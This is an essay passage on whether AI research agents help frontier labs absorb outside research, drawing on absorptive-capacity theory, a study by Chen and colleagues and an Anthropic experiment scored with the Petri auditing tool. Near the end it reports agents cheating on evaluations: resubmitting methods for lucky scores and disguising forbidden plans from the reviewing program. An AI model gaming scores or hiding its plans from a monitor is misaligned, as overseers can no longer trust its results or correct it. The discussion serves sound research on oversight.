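If agents can try out a published method in a few hours, a lab can assimilate it with very little effort. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, this raises the share of outside knowledge that a firm absorbs, even if its staff become no more expert. Agents also ease the shortage of attention, because a lab could have them test every relevant paper published in a week instead of only the few that its staff have time to read.

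However, agents also speed up a lab's own research. Suppose an engineer needs ten weeks to invent a method, or three weeks to get an outsider's method working. Using the outsider's method saves seven weeks, which is a good reason to read the paper. If agents cut the ten weeks to one day and the three weeks to half a day, using the outsider's method saves only half a day, and a lab that ignores it loses almost nothing. Whether labs take in more or less outside work will depend on whether agents reduce the time needed to invent methods faster than the time needed to get outsiders' methods working.

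Even then, outsiders could still contribute, because the agents could only work on faults that someone already knew how to measure. Most of the benchmarks in the study were public, and outside researchers had made many of them. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with nothing to improve. An outsider who discovers a new way for models to fail and builds a good test for it may therefore become more useful to labs than one who invents another remedy.

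Anthropic also tried the approach on one of its own models. Over about 60 hours, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best method closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. The agents optimized for a score from Petri, an automated auditing tool, instead of the public benchmarks, so labs may not always need outsiders to make tests either. This work reached the second stage of uptake, since Anthropic tested the result but didn't release it.

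Ideas from distant fields may gain the least from agents, which could widen the existing gap between ideas that look like machine learning and ideas that don't. The agents kept returning to whatever method dominated the literature, and the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly as their scores rose. Chen and colleagues could push them toward more novel methods by having another model reject familiar ones. When they checked the results with Petri, this worked much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Agents also can't test a lawyer's proposal for who should be allowed to stop a release by training a small model and scoring it in half an hour.

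Pedota (2026), who recently revised the theory, is more hopeful on this point. In *Minds and machines*, he argues that AI can link fields that people would never think to combine, because it learns from patterns in data and doesn't need to connect new material to concepts it already has. He adds four things to absorptive capacity: a firm's accumulated stock of data, its effort to gather more, the storing of employees' unwritten know-how in AI systems, and "cognitive duality", the firm's ability to combine the strengths of people and AI. Cognitive duality depends on close contact between experts in AI and experts in the subject.

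The evidence comes from 40 interviews at eight Italian firms, each with fewer than 250 employees. The firms sell AI as well as use it, so the people interviewed had a reason to speak well of it. Pedota says the model may not apply to very large firms. The agents at Anthropic made a narrow range of choices, which also seems to conflict with his claim about distant fields. However, he had in mind systems that find patterns in a company's data, while those agents were searching the literature for ways to raise a score.

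Cognitive duality is the most useful of the four conditions for thinking about frontier labs, because they have more AI expertise than anyone but few experts in fields such as aviation safety or hospital management. An agent could summarize the whole literature on hospital accidents in an afternoon, but the lab might have nobody who could tell whether the summary got the main points right.

Somebody also has to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Mostly, the agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in some cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. The researchers caught these cases partly because the agents revealed them in their written reasoning, which later models may not do.

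This limits how far agents could protect a lab from lockout. A lab that dissolved a team could, at very little cost, leave agents to follow the field and report anything important. But if everyone who understood the field had left, nobody could tell a real discovery from a lucky score, and the lab might reasonably ignore both.
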